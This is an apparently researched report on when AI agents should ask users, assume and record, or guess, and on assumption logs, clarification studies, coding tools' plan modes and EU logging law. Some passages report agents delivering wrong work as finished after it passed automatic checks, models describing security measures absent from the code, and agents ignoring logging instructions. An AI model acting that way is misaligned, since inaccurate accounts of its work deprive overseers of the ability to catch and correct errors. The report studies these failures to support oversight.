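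Reviewing agents could easily follow separate procedures, as in Porter and Votta's scenarios. For the mailing list, one agent could look for words with several meanings, another for claims about the data and a third for actions that nobody can undo. Software could merge their findings without a meeting, so none would be lost because a reviewer forgot it. However, human reviewers bring different knowledge to a document, while copies of one model may miss the same problems, as the matching solutions in Haing and colleagues' experiment suggest. Separate procedures might direct the copies to different problems, but none of them would know about the shops unless they could find that information somewhere.

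Fagan's savings depended on how fast people wrote code. His teams prepared at about 125 lines an hour and inspected about 150 lines an hour at the meeting. At those rates, a team of four would need 88 person-hours to inspect 1,500 lines of systems code, which an agent might write in minutes. Inspecting everything an agent writes would remove much of the advantage of using one. A team could instead inspect the agent's interpretation of the request before the agent starts work, which would take far less reading.

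The reassuring finding about ambiguity is the least likely to carry over to AI agents. The Dutch contractor distrusted the requirements and had about 17 months to work on them, including workshops with the customer. The mailing list agent had a few minutes to act on a request that looked clear, and it had no further conversation with the manager.

An agent could keep an assumption log more easily than a person, because it could search the documents after every task and would not need months to get used to the idea. But Ostacchini's log anticipated few failures partly because some assumptions leave no trace in any document until they fail, and an agent would not find these by searching the documents more often.

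The costs in this table are those of human teams:

| Practice | Errors it can catch | Strength of evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability links | Changes that overlook something connected to the changed code | Fairly strong for people with ready-made links, from two experiments; the study of defect rates cannot rule out other causes | Creating and updating the links, which the experiments did not measure |
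| Inspection of designs and code | Errors of logic, including omissions, and departures from the specification | Moderate: large effects on real projects, but few comparisons, reported by the method's inventor | 90 to 100 people-hours for a team of four in systems programming |
| Requirements inspection with a shared checklist | In principle, any kind of fault on the list | Moderate evidence that it works no better than unguided reading | Up to two hours of reading per person, plus a meeting |
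| Requirements inspection with separate scenarios | Inconsistent data types; incorrect, missing or ambiguous functions | Moderate: best method for both students and professionals, but with small documents and few professional teams | The same reading time, plus writing the scenarios; the meeting added nothing |
| Searching for ambiguities | Wording with more than one meaning | Moderate evidence that reviewers find a minority of them; weak evidence about how much harm this prevents | 4.5 hours for a team of three |
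| Discussing requirements with the customer | Misinterpretations, and possibly missing requirements | Weak: one failed project in which ambiguity did little damage | 180 hours of workshops on that project |
| Recording reasons | Changes that ignore why someone made a decision | Weak: mainly practitioners' opinions | Writing the records and keeping them current |
| Assumption log | Assumptions that stop being true | Weak: one team for three months, with no decrease in high-impact failures | Two to three hours a week for a small team |

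## When should an agent ask, and when should it assume and record?

In the mailing list example, the agent could have asked the marketing manager what she meant before deleting records, or gone ahead and listed its assumptions for her to check. Asking may be safer, but every question takes some of the time she hoped to save by delegating. The best choice varies from one assumption to the next, and a rough estimate of each option's downsides shows why.

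### Three options and their expected costs

For a single assumption, let:

- p be the chance that it is wrong
- L be the loss if it is wrong and nobody catches it
- r be the cost of repairing the damage if the overseer does catch it
- d be the chance that the overseer, reading the log, catches it
- m be the cost of reading the log entry
- c be the cost of a question that gets a correct answer

The expected costs are then:

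| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Guess silently | pL |
| Assume and record | m + p[dr + (1 − d)L] |
| Ask | c |

The overseer spends m on a recorded assumption whether or not it is wrong. If it is wrong, she either catches it and has to repair it, or misses it and suffers the full loss. The loss from a silent guess is simpler to calculate because there is no entry to check.

The following table uses invented numbers, in minutes of people's time, with d = 0.6, m = 1 and c = 10:

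| Assumption | p | L | r | Guess | Record | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2: "remove" means delete the record | 0.2 | 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 93 | 10 | Ask |
| A1: "inactive" means no purchase in the last 12 months | 0.05 | 200 | 20 | 10 | 5.6 | 10 | Record |
| A4: dates in the table are in UTC | 0.1 | 20 | 5 | 2 | 2.1 | 10 | Guess |

For example, the cost of recording A2 is 1 + 0.2 × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 1,000) = 93 minutes.

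Recording takes less of the overseer's time than guessing when m is less than pd(L − r), where pd is the chance that the entry exposes an error and L − r is the time the overseer saves by catching it. For A4, pd(L − r) is 0.9 minutes and reading the entry takes one minute, so guessing takes slightly less time.

Asking about A2 takes the least time unless p is below about 2%. Even if the manager caught every error in the log, recording A2 would take 21 minutes, because she would have to restore the records. The result for A1 is more sensitive to p. If p were 10% instead of 5%, recording would take 10.2 minutes and asking would be slightly faster. For A4, the difference between guessing and recording is too small to matter.

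The table also treats each assumption separately. Since the agent should ask about A2 anyway, it could add A1 to the same message. If the extra question took the manager only two more minutes, asking about A1 would take less time than recording it.

For decades, decision theorists have studied the choice between asking and guessing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966). *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents. The agent assigns a probability to each thing the user might mean. It then estimates how good its best action would be now, and how good its best action would be, on average, after hearing the answer to a question. The difference is the value of the question, and the agent asks only if this exceeds a penalty for asking. If the answer is always correct, the net value of asking is pL − c, which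 is 190 minutes for A2, zero for A1 and −8 minutes for A4.

Many earlier methods ask whenever the agent's confidence falls below a fixed threshold, regardless of how serious an error would be. Such an agent would be more likely to ask about A4 (90% sure) than A1 (95% sure), although an error in A1 is ten times as serious. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and shopping, the method of Dong and colleagues did at least as well as the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, they set the penalty for asking a question themselves, and in the guessing and diagnosis tasks they also set the value of a correct result. A deployed agent would often have to estimate both.

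Their method doesn't include recording as an option. For A1, it would rate asking and guessing equally, although the loss from recording is only slightly more than half the loss from either. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) comes closer, because its agent compares asking first with acting and letting the user correct it. A log might make users more likely to correct a wrong assumption when the result looks fine.

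### Searching, waiting and choosing the safer reading

The table omits A3, the assumption that the orders table holds every purchase, because the agent might be able to settle it without asking the manager. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) includes this possibility in a mathematical model of agents that lack a piece of information. Suppose we count a search as one minute and it has a 70% chance of settling A3. If the agent asks only when the search fails, the expected total is 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 minutes, compared with 10 for asking immediately.

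Each repeated search is less useful than the last because each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't there. In one of their examples, there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and if they do, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. If the earlier ones fail, the second has a 21% chance and the third 14%. In the model, a successful search always gives the right answer, which is optimistic for A3. An agent might find no other sales table in the company's database and wrongly conclude that A3 is true, when the tills use a separate system.

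The model also shows that an agent with other work to do should sometimes ask earlier, since the person can answer while it continues. In one example, giving the agent one extra step of work makes it best to ask immediately instead of searching first, and the chance that the human has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. Wang and colleagues therefore warn against judging agents only by how rarely they ask.

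How much a question delays other work also depends on who else is waiting. Suppose one person oversees an urgent task whose missing information is probably in the records, and a less urgent one whose information probably isn't. She should answer the urgent question first. But if a third task needs information that only she has, she should start with the less urgent question, because the agent on the urgent task will probably find its own answer and leave her free for the third. A priority score calculated for each task separately can't produce both orders. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that took account of how pairs of tasks delay each other had an average cost 18% to 31% lower than three common rules. Agents in this model can't finish a task on an unconfirmed assumption, so the results don't show when it would be better to assume and record.

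An agent can also choose the interpretation that does the least harm if it is wrong, even if it is not the most likely. For A2, it could stop the mailings but keep the records. This would probably be wrong, since the figures above give an 80% chance that the manager wanted the records deleted, but deleting them later is easy. If the loss were 10 minutes and the repair took 2, acting on this interpretation and recording it would take 1 + 0.8 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10), or about 5 minutes on average, half as long as asking. Asking would be better again if the loss from keeping personal data longer than necessary could exceed about 25 minutes.

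### Inputs that an agent may estimate badly

An agent can estimate m from the length of the entry, but the other inputs are harder:

- **p:** An agent cannot estimate the chance of error for an assumption it hasn't noticed, and agents often fail to notice gaps. Trying the task several times may not help either, since Haing and colleagues found that a model's solutions usually made the same guess, right or wrong.
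- **L and r:** These depend on facts about the company, such as whether it has a backup and what else uses the customer records. The repair also becomes more expensive as later work builds on the mistake.
- **d:** This depends on whether the overseer reads the log and knows enough to recognise the error. The marketing manager would probably spot a false A3, but not a false A4. The chance also falls as the log gets longer.
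- **c:** This depends on how busy the user is and whether she knows the answer.

The user can supply some of this information. *LHAW* (2026) varied how an agent's instructions described the user. For example, one version described someone available to answer questions, and another described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. The more valuable the user's time was said to be, the more each of the agent's questions improved the result.

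A company could also set rules for the most serious mistakes. In the table, L ranges from 20 to 1,000 minutes, so a large error in L can easily cancel the benefit of estimating p carefully. If a rule said that agents must always ask before deleting customer records, the agent would ask about A2 without calculating anything.

### How much asking helps

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could get the information they needed by asking. Its 100 tasks came from software jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. A coding agent received an incomplete request and could ask any number of questions. A model that knew the full requirements answered as the client, and another model checked those answers. The agent then built the software without further help, and passed only if the result met every acceptance test.

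For two models, they compared this procedure with no questions at all and with complete requirements from the start:

| Model | No questions | Questions before coding | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The best of the nine models they tested, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of the tasks after asking questions.

The pass rates without questions are very low partly because a single missed requirement fails the whole task. Without asking, GPT-5.6 Luna still met 37.5% of the individual requirements on average, compared with 82.7% after asking. The tests also relied on details that an agent might not have been able to guess, such as how to start the program.

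The agents tended to stop asking too soon, even though the scoring did not penalise extra questions. By the end of the conversation, the client had fully explained an average of only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. Every task needed clarification, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents can identify unnecessary questions.

Agents sometimes misunderstood even correct answers. In a separate run, Li and colleagues asked the agents to explain the requirements, and the agents gave wrong answers on 2.8% to 6.4% of the hidden requirements that the client had fully explained. If the agent had a 5% chance of misunderstanding the manager's answer about A2, and nobody caught the mistake, the expected time lost by asking would be 10 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 60 minutes instead of 10. Recording how the agent understood the answer would reduce this to 34 minutes. The real risk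 should be smaller, because a yes-or-no question about deletion is much simpler than most software requirements. Even so, an agent may need to log the answers it receives as well as its guesses.

Asking before coding also worked better than mixing the two. When the agents could keep asking while they worked, the pass rate fell from 49% to 26% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 39% to 13% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Li and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the agents may have confused assumptions they had already dropped with the current requirements. If so, a log that marks old assumptions as superseded might help.

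### Training agents to ask better questions

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which questions are worth asking about software bugs in *Asking What Matters*. They had GPT-5 remove one to three kinds of information from bug reports, then measured how often a coding agent could still fix the bug. Across 700 shortened reports, success fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Information about the error, such as the message shown when the program failed, had the strongest association with success. Details of how to implement the fix came next, ahead of a description of the expected behaviour. This order is tentative because the uncertainty ranges overlap, but it makes sense that an error message helps an agent find the faulty code.

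They also looked at which questions users could answer, counting a question as answerable if the original report contained the missing information. Good questions asked for something the user could see or copy, such as an error trace, while poor ones asked about the program's internal workings, such as the order in which hidden components run.

They then used both findings to train CLARITI, a small model that writes questions for a separate coding agent. The training rewarded questions that did not repeat the report, were not generic, had answers the user could give, and concerned the most useful kinds of information. On 250 shortened reports, the results were:

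| Questions from | Bugs fixed | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI fixed only three more bugs than GPT-5, so its main advantage is that it asked fewer questions. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues left out the reward for answerable questions, the success rate dropped to 24.4%, barely higher than with no questions.

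Even so, only about 37% of the questions from either model were answerable, and c is based on getting a correct answer. If the agent got one only 37% of the time and otherwise recorded its assumption, asking about A2 would take an average of 10 + 0.63 × 93, or about 69 minutes. That is still less than the 93 minutes for recording, but much more than the 10 minutes for a question that is always answered correctly. The manager could almost certainly say whether she wanted the records deleted, so this problem matters more for technical questions.

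A question can also be answerable and informative but useless. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. The agent would learn something new by asking which airline the user prefers, but the answer would not help it choose, whereas asking when the user has to arrive would.

CLEAT trains agents to recognise this difference through paired trials:

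1. The agent reaches a certain point in a conversation with a simulated user.
2. It continues from there several times after asking a particular question.
3. It also continues several times from the same point without that question, though it can still ask others on its own initiative.
4. The difference between the average scores is the value of the question.

A second model learns to predict this value, and the trained agent asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. The researchers keep updating the predictions during training because a question becomes more valuable if the agent learns to use the answer, and less valuable if it learns to manage without it.

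A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way had the highest average score in all ten test settings. It scored 63.7% on travel planning, against 50.5% for the next best method, but some of its other leads were small enough to be due to chance. On one set of requests with missing information, it answered 48.4% correctly but resolved every missing point in only 34.9%, so some of its correct answers must have depended on correct guesses. The training needs many versions of the same conversation with the same hidden goal, which would be very hard to get from real users.

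### Fifty engineering briefs

The most direct evidence on asking and recording comes from Yang and Wang (2026), in *From Topology-Optimization Brief to Solver-Checked Release*. Their system, AgenticTO, designs mechanical parts. An agent turns an engineer's written brief into a specification of the part's size, supports and loads. Other software then calculates where to put the material to make the part as stiff as possible.

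Yang and Wang wrote 50 briefs. Forty contained everything the agent needed, seven left out something important, and three described impossible tasks that the agent should refuse. They tested GPT-6.1-Sol under several conditions:

| What the agent could do | Right | Wrong but delivered as finished | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the specification without tools | 37 | 1 | None allowed |
| Use tools, but guess anything missing | 44 | 6 | None allowed |
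| Use tools and ask questions | 50 | 0 | 59 |
| Use tools and tag the source of each item, but guess anything missing | 42 | 8 | None allowed |
| Use tools and tags, and ask only about items tagged "assumed" | 47 | 3 | 6 |

The tools helped the agent write valid specifications, but it also delivered more specifications that were wrong. Five of the six errors in the second row were guesses about missing facts. In the sixth, the agent gave a television bracket solid parts that the brief had not requested. All six specifications passed the system's 13 automatic checks, which test whether a problem is solvable but not whether it is the one the engineer meant. In the worst case, the design had almost nothing to carry the intended load.

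When the agent could ask, it got all 50 briefs right, but 45 of its 59 questions were about 26 briefs that were already complete. Some of these questions may still have been useful, since Yang and Wang did not check whether each brief contained the answer, and the agent did correct the television bracket. The answers came from what they call an oracle, a program with access to the reference specification that could supply the right facts even when none of the agent's suggested answers was correct. A real engineer might be unsure or misunderstand the question, so the perfect score is an upper limit.

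The tags worked somewhat like an assumption log. The agent marked each item as stated in the brief, derived from it, assumed, or answered by the user. In the condition with tags but no questions, all eight wrong specifications had an "assumed" tag on something that was wrong. But many correct specifications also had "assumed" tags, so an engineer would have had to review 33 of the 47 delivered specifications to find the eight wrong ones. This count leaves out tags on material properties, which the agent often marked as assumed after looking them up.

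Allowing questions only about assumed items removed all the questions about complete briefs, but it also lost three of the 50 correct results. In each of the three cases, the agent had tagged the faulty item as "assumed" but did not ask about it. One brief was for a camera mount "as light as practical" and didn't give an amount of material, so the agent picked one.

The wording of the instructions may have contributed. Yang and Wang told the agent to ask about gaps that changed the design in the unrestricted condition, but told it only that it "may" ask in the restricted one. Three lost results out of 50 could also be due to chance, and Yang and Wang themselves judged which disputed specifications were correct.

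If a question takes 10 minutes, as in the mailing list example, the results suggest that the benefits of asking diminish quickly. Asking the six restricted questions was associated with three fewer wrong specifications than guessing, at 20 minutes per error. Asking the other 53 questions was associated with a further reduction of three, at about 177 minutes per error. That could be worthwhile for a part that someone will manufacture, but probably not for an early sketch. Reviewing the 33 flagged specifications for 10 minutes each would take about 41 minutes per error, if the engineer recognised every error. These comparisons are rough because the number of errors also varied between runs.

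Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently with similar instructions. It asked only seven questions in the unrestricted condition, none about complete briefs, and delivered four wrong specifications. How often an agent asks therefore depends partly on the model, so switching models may change how often a company's staff are interrupted.

Software could instead require an agent to resolve certain assumptions before it continues. For the mailing list, it could block the delete command until the manager had answered the question about A2. Yang and Wang suggest a similar rule for items that change the design and are tagged "assumed", but they have not tested it. They also warn that too many compulsory questions could make the system tedious to use. The rule would also miss errors the agent does not recognise as assumptions. With the restricted questions, one of Claude Opus 5.5's three errors was a material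 stiffness in the wrong units, which the model had tagged as "stated".

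## What should a log entry contain, and can an agent write one?

In Yang and Wang's experiment with engineering briefs, an "assumed" tag marked items for the engineer to review, but it didn't include the alternatives the agent had rejected or the consequences of a mistake. A log entry must include both, because the overseer may have no other information.

To understand, check and reverse an assumption, the user needs a plain statement of it, the work that depends on it, a way to test it and a way to undo it. Four more fields are useful. The words or gap that prompted the assumption let her compare it with what she asked for. The rejected alternatives help her recognise the meaning she intended without having to think of it herself. The harm a mistake would do helps her judge whether the entry is worth her time, and a status shows whether anyone has confirmed the assumption.

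The table shows two entries for A2, the assumption that "remove" means delete the customer's record. Both describe the situation just before the agent runs the delete command.

| Field | A useful entry | A useless entry |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | "Remove" means delete the customer's whole record, not just stop the mailings | Standard interpretation of the removal request |
| Source | The words "remove inactive customers from the mailing list"; the request doesn't mention keeping the records | User request |
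| Rejected alternatives | Keep the record and stop the mailings; move the record to an archive | None |
| Dependent work | The delete command, which covers 1,140 customers | Database operations |
| Harm if wrong | The company loses the contact details of customers it meant to keep | Low |
| How to check | Ask the marketing manager: "Do you want to keep these customers' records?" | Review the results |
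| How to reverse | Nothing to reverse yet; after deletion, only from a backup, and the agent hasn't confirmed that one exists | Restore if necessary |
| Status | Proposed; deletion on hold until the manager answers | Complete |

Every field in the useless entry is filled in, but the words would fit almost any request. A manager who followed "Review the results" would see a list of deletions that looks the same whether or not she wanted the records deleted. A manager who only wanted to stop the mailings would find that option under the rejected alternatives in the useful entry, in time to prevent the deletion.

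### How AssumptionMiner writes entries

AssumptionMiner, the tool that Wu presented in July 2026, produces entries of this kind for program code. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes code from the developer's prompt.
2. A model receives the prompt and the finished code. Its instructions have two phases. It first lists every design decision in the code that the prompt doesn't require, with at least one realistic alternative for each. It then puts the list into a fixed format.
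3. Software converts the code into a syntax tree, which shows how the program is built from parts such as functions, loops and assignments. For each assumption, it searches the types of part that suit the assumption's category for words from the entry, then narrows the match to as few lines as it can.
4. The developer reads the entries next to the code. Pointing at an entry highlights the lines linked to it.
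5. If the developer changes an assumption, a model rewrites only the linked lines. It sees up to five lines of context on either side, and the rest of the program stays as it was.

Wu extracts the assumptions through a separate request about code that already exists, despite describing the code and the assumptions as products of "a single augmented generation step". The record includes the model's reason for each choice, but a model that reads the code afterwards can only infer that reason, even if it wrote the code itself. The advantage of a separate request is that a different model can do the extraction.

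The record also has an ID, a category, a description, the alternatives, the linked lines, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a severity of low, medium or high. It has no fields for the assumption's status, the words that prompted it, how to check it or how to reverse it. If A2 had a severity of "high", the marketing manager would know to worry about it, but not what she might lose. Reversal matters less for code that nobody has run, because the developer can generate it again.

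Wu sorts assumptions into six categories:

| Category | Example | Share of the 180 benchmark tasks | Number of assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation | The list is not empty | 86% | 203 |
| Data format | Return the positions of two numbers, not the numbers | 75% | 143 |
| Error policy | Return "False" for bad input instead of raising an error | 81% | 166 |
| Persistence | Keep login sessions in memory, not in a database | 4% | 8 |
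| Performance | Use a faster method that needs more memory | 76% | 151 |
| Security | Store passwords with MD5, an outdated way of scrambling them | 3% | 5 |

These categories describe choices inside a program. A2 would probably count as persistence, but A3, the assumption that the orders table holds every purchase, doesn't clearly fit any category because it is a claim about the company.

### What an F1 of 0.66 means for an overseer

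The benchmark consists of 180 Python tasks averaging 11 lines of code. Wu took 150 from two standard test sets and wrote the other 30 to be ambiguous. GPT-4o compiled the reference list of 676 assumptions. Two developers, one of them Wu, checked the 111 assumptions from the 30 new tasks and rejected two, so people have verified 109 of the 676.

The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of a tool's entries that are correct) and recall (the share of the reference assumptions that it finds). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. GPT-4o had an advantage because it wrote the reference list. Excluding GPT-4o, the best F1 was 0.816, from combining the answers of two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. A simple program that looked for assumptions in the code's comments scored 0.225.

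The 0.816 is much less impressive than it looks, because an entry counted as correct if its category was right, whatever it described. Four categories each occur in at least three-quarters of the tasks. A program that ignored the code and listed one assumption in each of those categories for every task would produce 720 entries. About 572 would count as correct, for an F1 of about 0.82, roughly equal to the best open-model result.

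Wu also reports a stricter and more useful score, which counts a match only if the entry describes the same decision as the reference, judged by numerically comparing the meanings of the two sentences. The combined models scored 0.66. They produced 689 entries, so about 450 matched one of the 676 reference assumptions. A typical task had just under four reference assumptions, so its log would contain two or three of them, miss at least one, and include at least one entry that matched none.

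An overseer can dismiss a mistaken entry but can't tell that an entry is missing. If the tool missed each assumption independently with a probability of one-third, its log would be complete for only about one task in five. The manager could use such a log to find some of the agent's guesses, but if A2 weren't in it, she couldn't conclude that the agent had kept the records.

These figures are approximate. An unmatched entry may be a real assumption that GPT-4o left out of the reference list, and the automatic comparison agreed with human judgement on only 24 of 30 sample pairs. The log that combines the two models' answers keeps at most one entry per category, which also limits the score. In the example of finding two numbers that add up to a target, the code assumes there is only one such pair, and returns an empty list if there is none. Both choices belong to the error policy category,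 so the combined log would have to omit one. All the models in the experiment date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

The scores are least informative about security assumptions, which could do the most damage. For example, a program that stores passwords with MD5 can pass every functional test and still expose its users. Only five of the 676 assumptions concern security, all from tasks that Wu wrote specially, so a tool could miss all five and its overall score would hardly drop. Even with the lenient scoring, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B found three of the five and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite found four, though five cases are too few to estimate a rate.

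The models also described security measures that were not in the code. For example, one entry listed a one-hour expiry for login tokens, but the code had no expiry. Such an error is worse than an omission because it gives the overseer a reason not to check the code.

### Finding and changing the code behind an assumption

Wu tested the tool's links between assumptions and code on the 109 verified assumptions. A link passed if the lines shared by the tool's selection and the correct selection made up at least half of the lines in either. Two-thirds of the correct selections were a single line, and in those cases a link to three lines would fail even if it included the right one.

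The standard version passed for 56.9% of assumptions. A plain keyword search passed for 60.6%, though on average its selections overlapped slightly less with the correct lines. When Qwen2.5-Coder-32B chose the lines instead, the share rose to 64.2%. Even then, a developer would see the wrong lines, or too many of them, for more than a third of the assumptions.

To test revisions, Wu took the most severe assumption in each of the 180 tasks and replaced it with the first alternative in its entry. GPT-4o then updated the code in four ways:

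| Method | Average change, as a share of the program's length | Programs that compiled |
|---|---|---|
| AssumptionMiner: rewrite only the linked lines | 24% | 83% |
| Give the model the whole program to edit | 31% | 100% |
| Generate the function again | 55% | 100% |
| Rewrite the prompt and start again | 57% | 100% |

A small change is easier to review, but it is useful only if it is correct. A tool that ignored the new assumption and changed nothing would get the best possible score in both columns. Wu didn't test whether the revised programs worked or followed the new assumption.

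In most of the programs that failed to compile, a revision had broken another part of the code. In one example, the model replaced MD5 with a safer method, but the code that handled wrong passwords still relied on MD5. Wu suggests rechecking all the links after each revision, but this is still untested. Until it is tested, giving a model the whole program and the revised entry looks safer, since that approach changed only slightly more text and every resulting program compiled.

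### A checklist of doubts

An agent can also produce entries by working backwards from the claim that its work is good enough. *Abductive Vibe Coding* (Murphy, Babikian and Chechik, 2026) proposes a method for vibe coding, in which people generate code by describing what they want. "Abductive" refers to reasoning by forming hypotheses. The method treats the agent as entirely untrustworthy, so everything the agent offers in support of its code is a hypothesis that someone has to check.

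The agent starts with the claim that the code is adequate. It breaks this into smaller claims that together would make it true, and breaks those down in turn until each remaining claim is specific enough to check. The result, called a rationale, is a tree much like an argument in Goal Structuring Notation. Software then tries to prove that each step is valid and that each claim at the bottom is true. Anything it can't prove goes on a checklist for the user, and if every item on the checklist is true, the code is adequate.

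In their example, Alice wants a program that flags bank accounts for possible money laundering. One of her requirements is that the program's explanations must not accuse anyone or speculate. Software can't judge that, but it can confirm that every explanation the program gives comes from a list of seven fixed phrases, so Alice only has to read those seven. Another requirement is that the scoring should follow good practice in the field. The agent splits this into four claims, one of which is that the risk levels reflect official guidelines. Alice has to check the claims that software can't and decide whether the four are enough.

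Alice could miss an assumption in that last decision. The program counts transactions of 100,000 or more without considering the currency, and none of the claims in the rationale mentions currency. She would have to think of currency herself when she decided whether the four claims covered everything.

The example contains another change that is easy to miss. Alice asked for an integer risk score, but the agent's translation of her request into formal logic required only a real number, which allows decimals. The program does return a decimal, so the formal check would accept something Alice hadn't asked for. She has a chance to notice, because the translation is on the checklist. The difference may be harmless here, but it shows that an agent can make an interpretive choice while writing the document meant to expose such choices.

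Murphy and colleagues haven't yet evaluated the method, and they revised some of the example by hand. The method could improve on AssumptionMiner by turning a claim that the code needs but the agent can't prove into an explicit task for someone. For the mailing list, an attempt to show that the program deletes only inactive customers would fail without A3. An agent that skipped a step could still leave A3 out, but software that checked the argument might then report the gap.

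### What current tools record

Several coding tools already keep written records that could include assumptions. GitHub's Spec Kit takes an agent through four stages (specification, plan, tasks and implementation), with a text file from each stage feeding the next. A user's copy of its *spec template* shows how the agent marks missing information. A requirement to keep user data has the note "NEEDS CLARIFICATION: retention period not specified" where the period should be, so a reader can see what is missing and which requirement it affects.

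The markers are temporary, since the template's checklist requires that none remain. It also requires the specification to identify its assumptions. SkillsMP's *speckit-clarify* describes a command that can resolve markers by asking the user up to five questions and writing the answers into the specification. Documentation hosted by Mintlify shows the answers in a separate section, as dated question-and-answer pairs. This preserves the source of a decision, but only where the agent knew to ask. Context7's *Spec Kit*, a summary of the toolkit, mentions a maximum of three markers per specification. An agent that finds ten gaps would then have to settle the other seven itself or leave them for later questions.

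Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon, creates three files for each new feature, according to its documentation. One contains the requirements and their acceptance criteria, another the design, and the third a list of tasks. According to Kiro's *Specs*, users can also choose a quick version that generates all three without stopping for approval.

Kiro has an optional check that searches the requirements for conflicts, missing edge cases and unstated assumptions, then asks the user about them. Kiro's *Analyze Requirements* describes unstated assumptions as references to undefined concepts or behaviours. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* notes that ambiguity is hard to detect because it concerns what a specification leaves out. The check also runs after Kiro has turned the prompt into requirements. If the agent has already written "delete the customer's record" in place of "remove", nothing in the document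 is undefined, and the check may not ask about the change.

Other tools have a plan mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before changing anything. The agent in Cursor's *Plan Mode* asks questions, reads the code and writes a plan that the user can edit. Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* describes a similar mode in which the agent can't modify any files except its own plans. A user who reads a plan containing "delete 1,140 customer records" can object before the agent deletes them, even if the agent never labels this as an assumption.

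The few plans that developers publish rarely seem to go further than that. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) searched 36,710 software projects and found 85 saved plans in ten of them. Implementation steps appeared in 54 plans, the files to change in 46, and tests in 40. None of the study's nine categories was for assumptions. The closest, design constraints and decisions, appeared in 21 plans. No plan was written mainly to clarify requirements.

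One developer contributed 67 of the 85 plans, so the sample is weak evidence of how other people work. Cursor saves plans in the user's home directory by default, where researchers can't see them. Abubakar and colleagues also classified whole sections of each plan, so they could have missed an assumption stated in the middle of a list of steps.

OpenAI's execution plans come closer to an assumption log. OpenAI's *Code modernization* recommends them for long projects with its coding agent, Codex. According to a copy of the instructions hosted by Morph, the agent must keep a log in the plan of each decision and its reason, date and author. The plan alone is meant to be enough for someone to resume the work. These fields would let the manager find the decision "delete the records" and learn why the agent made it. They don't include the rejected alternatives, the harm if the decision is wrong,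 how to check it or whether anyone has agreed to it.

Users may learn about some of the choices only from this log. In *exec plans*, one user's version of the instructions from skills.sh, the agent asks its questions while planning. Once it starts work, it must "resolve ambiguities autonomously" and move on to the next milestone without asking.

### Asking for a log doesn't guarantee one

Most of these records depend on an agent following written instructions. *Automated Decision Logs in AI-Assisted Coding* (Osmani, November 2024) already advised developers to tell each tool to record what it did, how and why. Osmani found such a log very useful in practice, but warned developers to review it regularly and not to trust it blindly.

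Research on a different kind of log provides some indirect evidence of how well agents follow such instructions. Programs often contain statements that record events while the program runs, such as an error and the time it occurred. Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, examined these statements in 4,550 pull requests (proposed code changes) by agents. They report that agents failed to comply with logging requests 67% of the time.

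That 67% comes from only 15 pull requests. The researchers could see an explicit instruction about logging in only 61 of the pull requests, and in 15 of these the instruction was in the task description. Agents failed to follow 10 of those 15. They didn't follow detailed instructions more often than vague ones: they followed three of the 11 that gave specifics such as files or log levels, and two of the four that were vague.

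The other 46 instructions were in files of general project rules. Agents followed only three of the 36 that called for more logging. But they may not have received the files, and a general rule such as "log all errors" may not have applied to every change. The remaining ten, all from one project, told agents to remove temporary logging. Agents complied with all ten, possibly because they hadn't added any temporary logging.

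Keeping an assumption log is also a different task, since the agent has to describe its own choices instead of adding logging statements to a program. The study therefore gives reason for caution about relying on prompts, but it doesn't estimate how often agents would skip log entries. Ouatiti and colleagues recommend automatic checks that block code without the required logging. Software could similarly require a log entry before an agent runs certain commands. AssumptionMiner's separate extraction step also helps, because an agent busy with the main task can't forget to do it.

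A check of this kind can ensure that an entry exists, but not that it is useful or accurate. Software that only looked for empty fields would accept the useless entry for A2, as well as a detailed entry that didn't match what the agent had done.

### The EU's logging duty

The law requires some AI systems to keep logs, but not of this kind. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify situations in which the system may pose a risk or has been substantially modified. They must also help the provider monitor the system after selling it and the organisation using it monitor its operation. Other articles require both to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

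The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments agreed in 2026 postpone it to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, as in recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't mention assumptions, interpretations or the reasons for a decision, though one could argue that an interpretive choice belongs in the log because it is relevant to identifying a risk.

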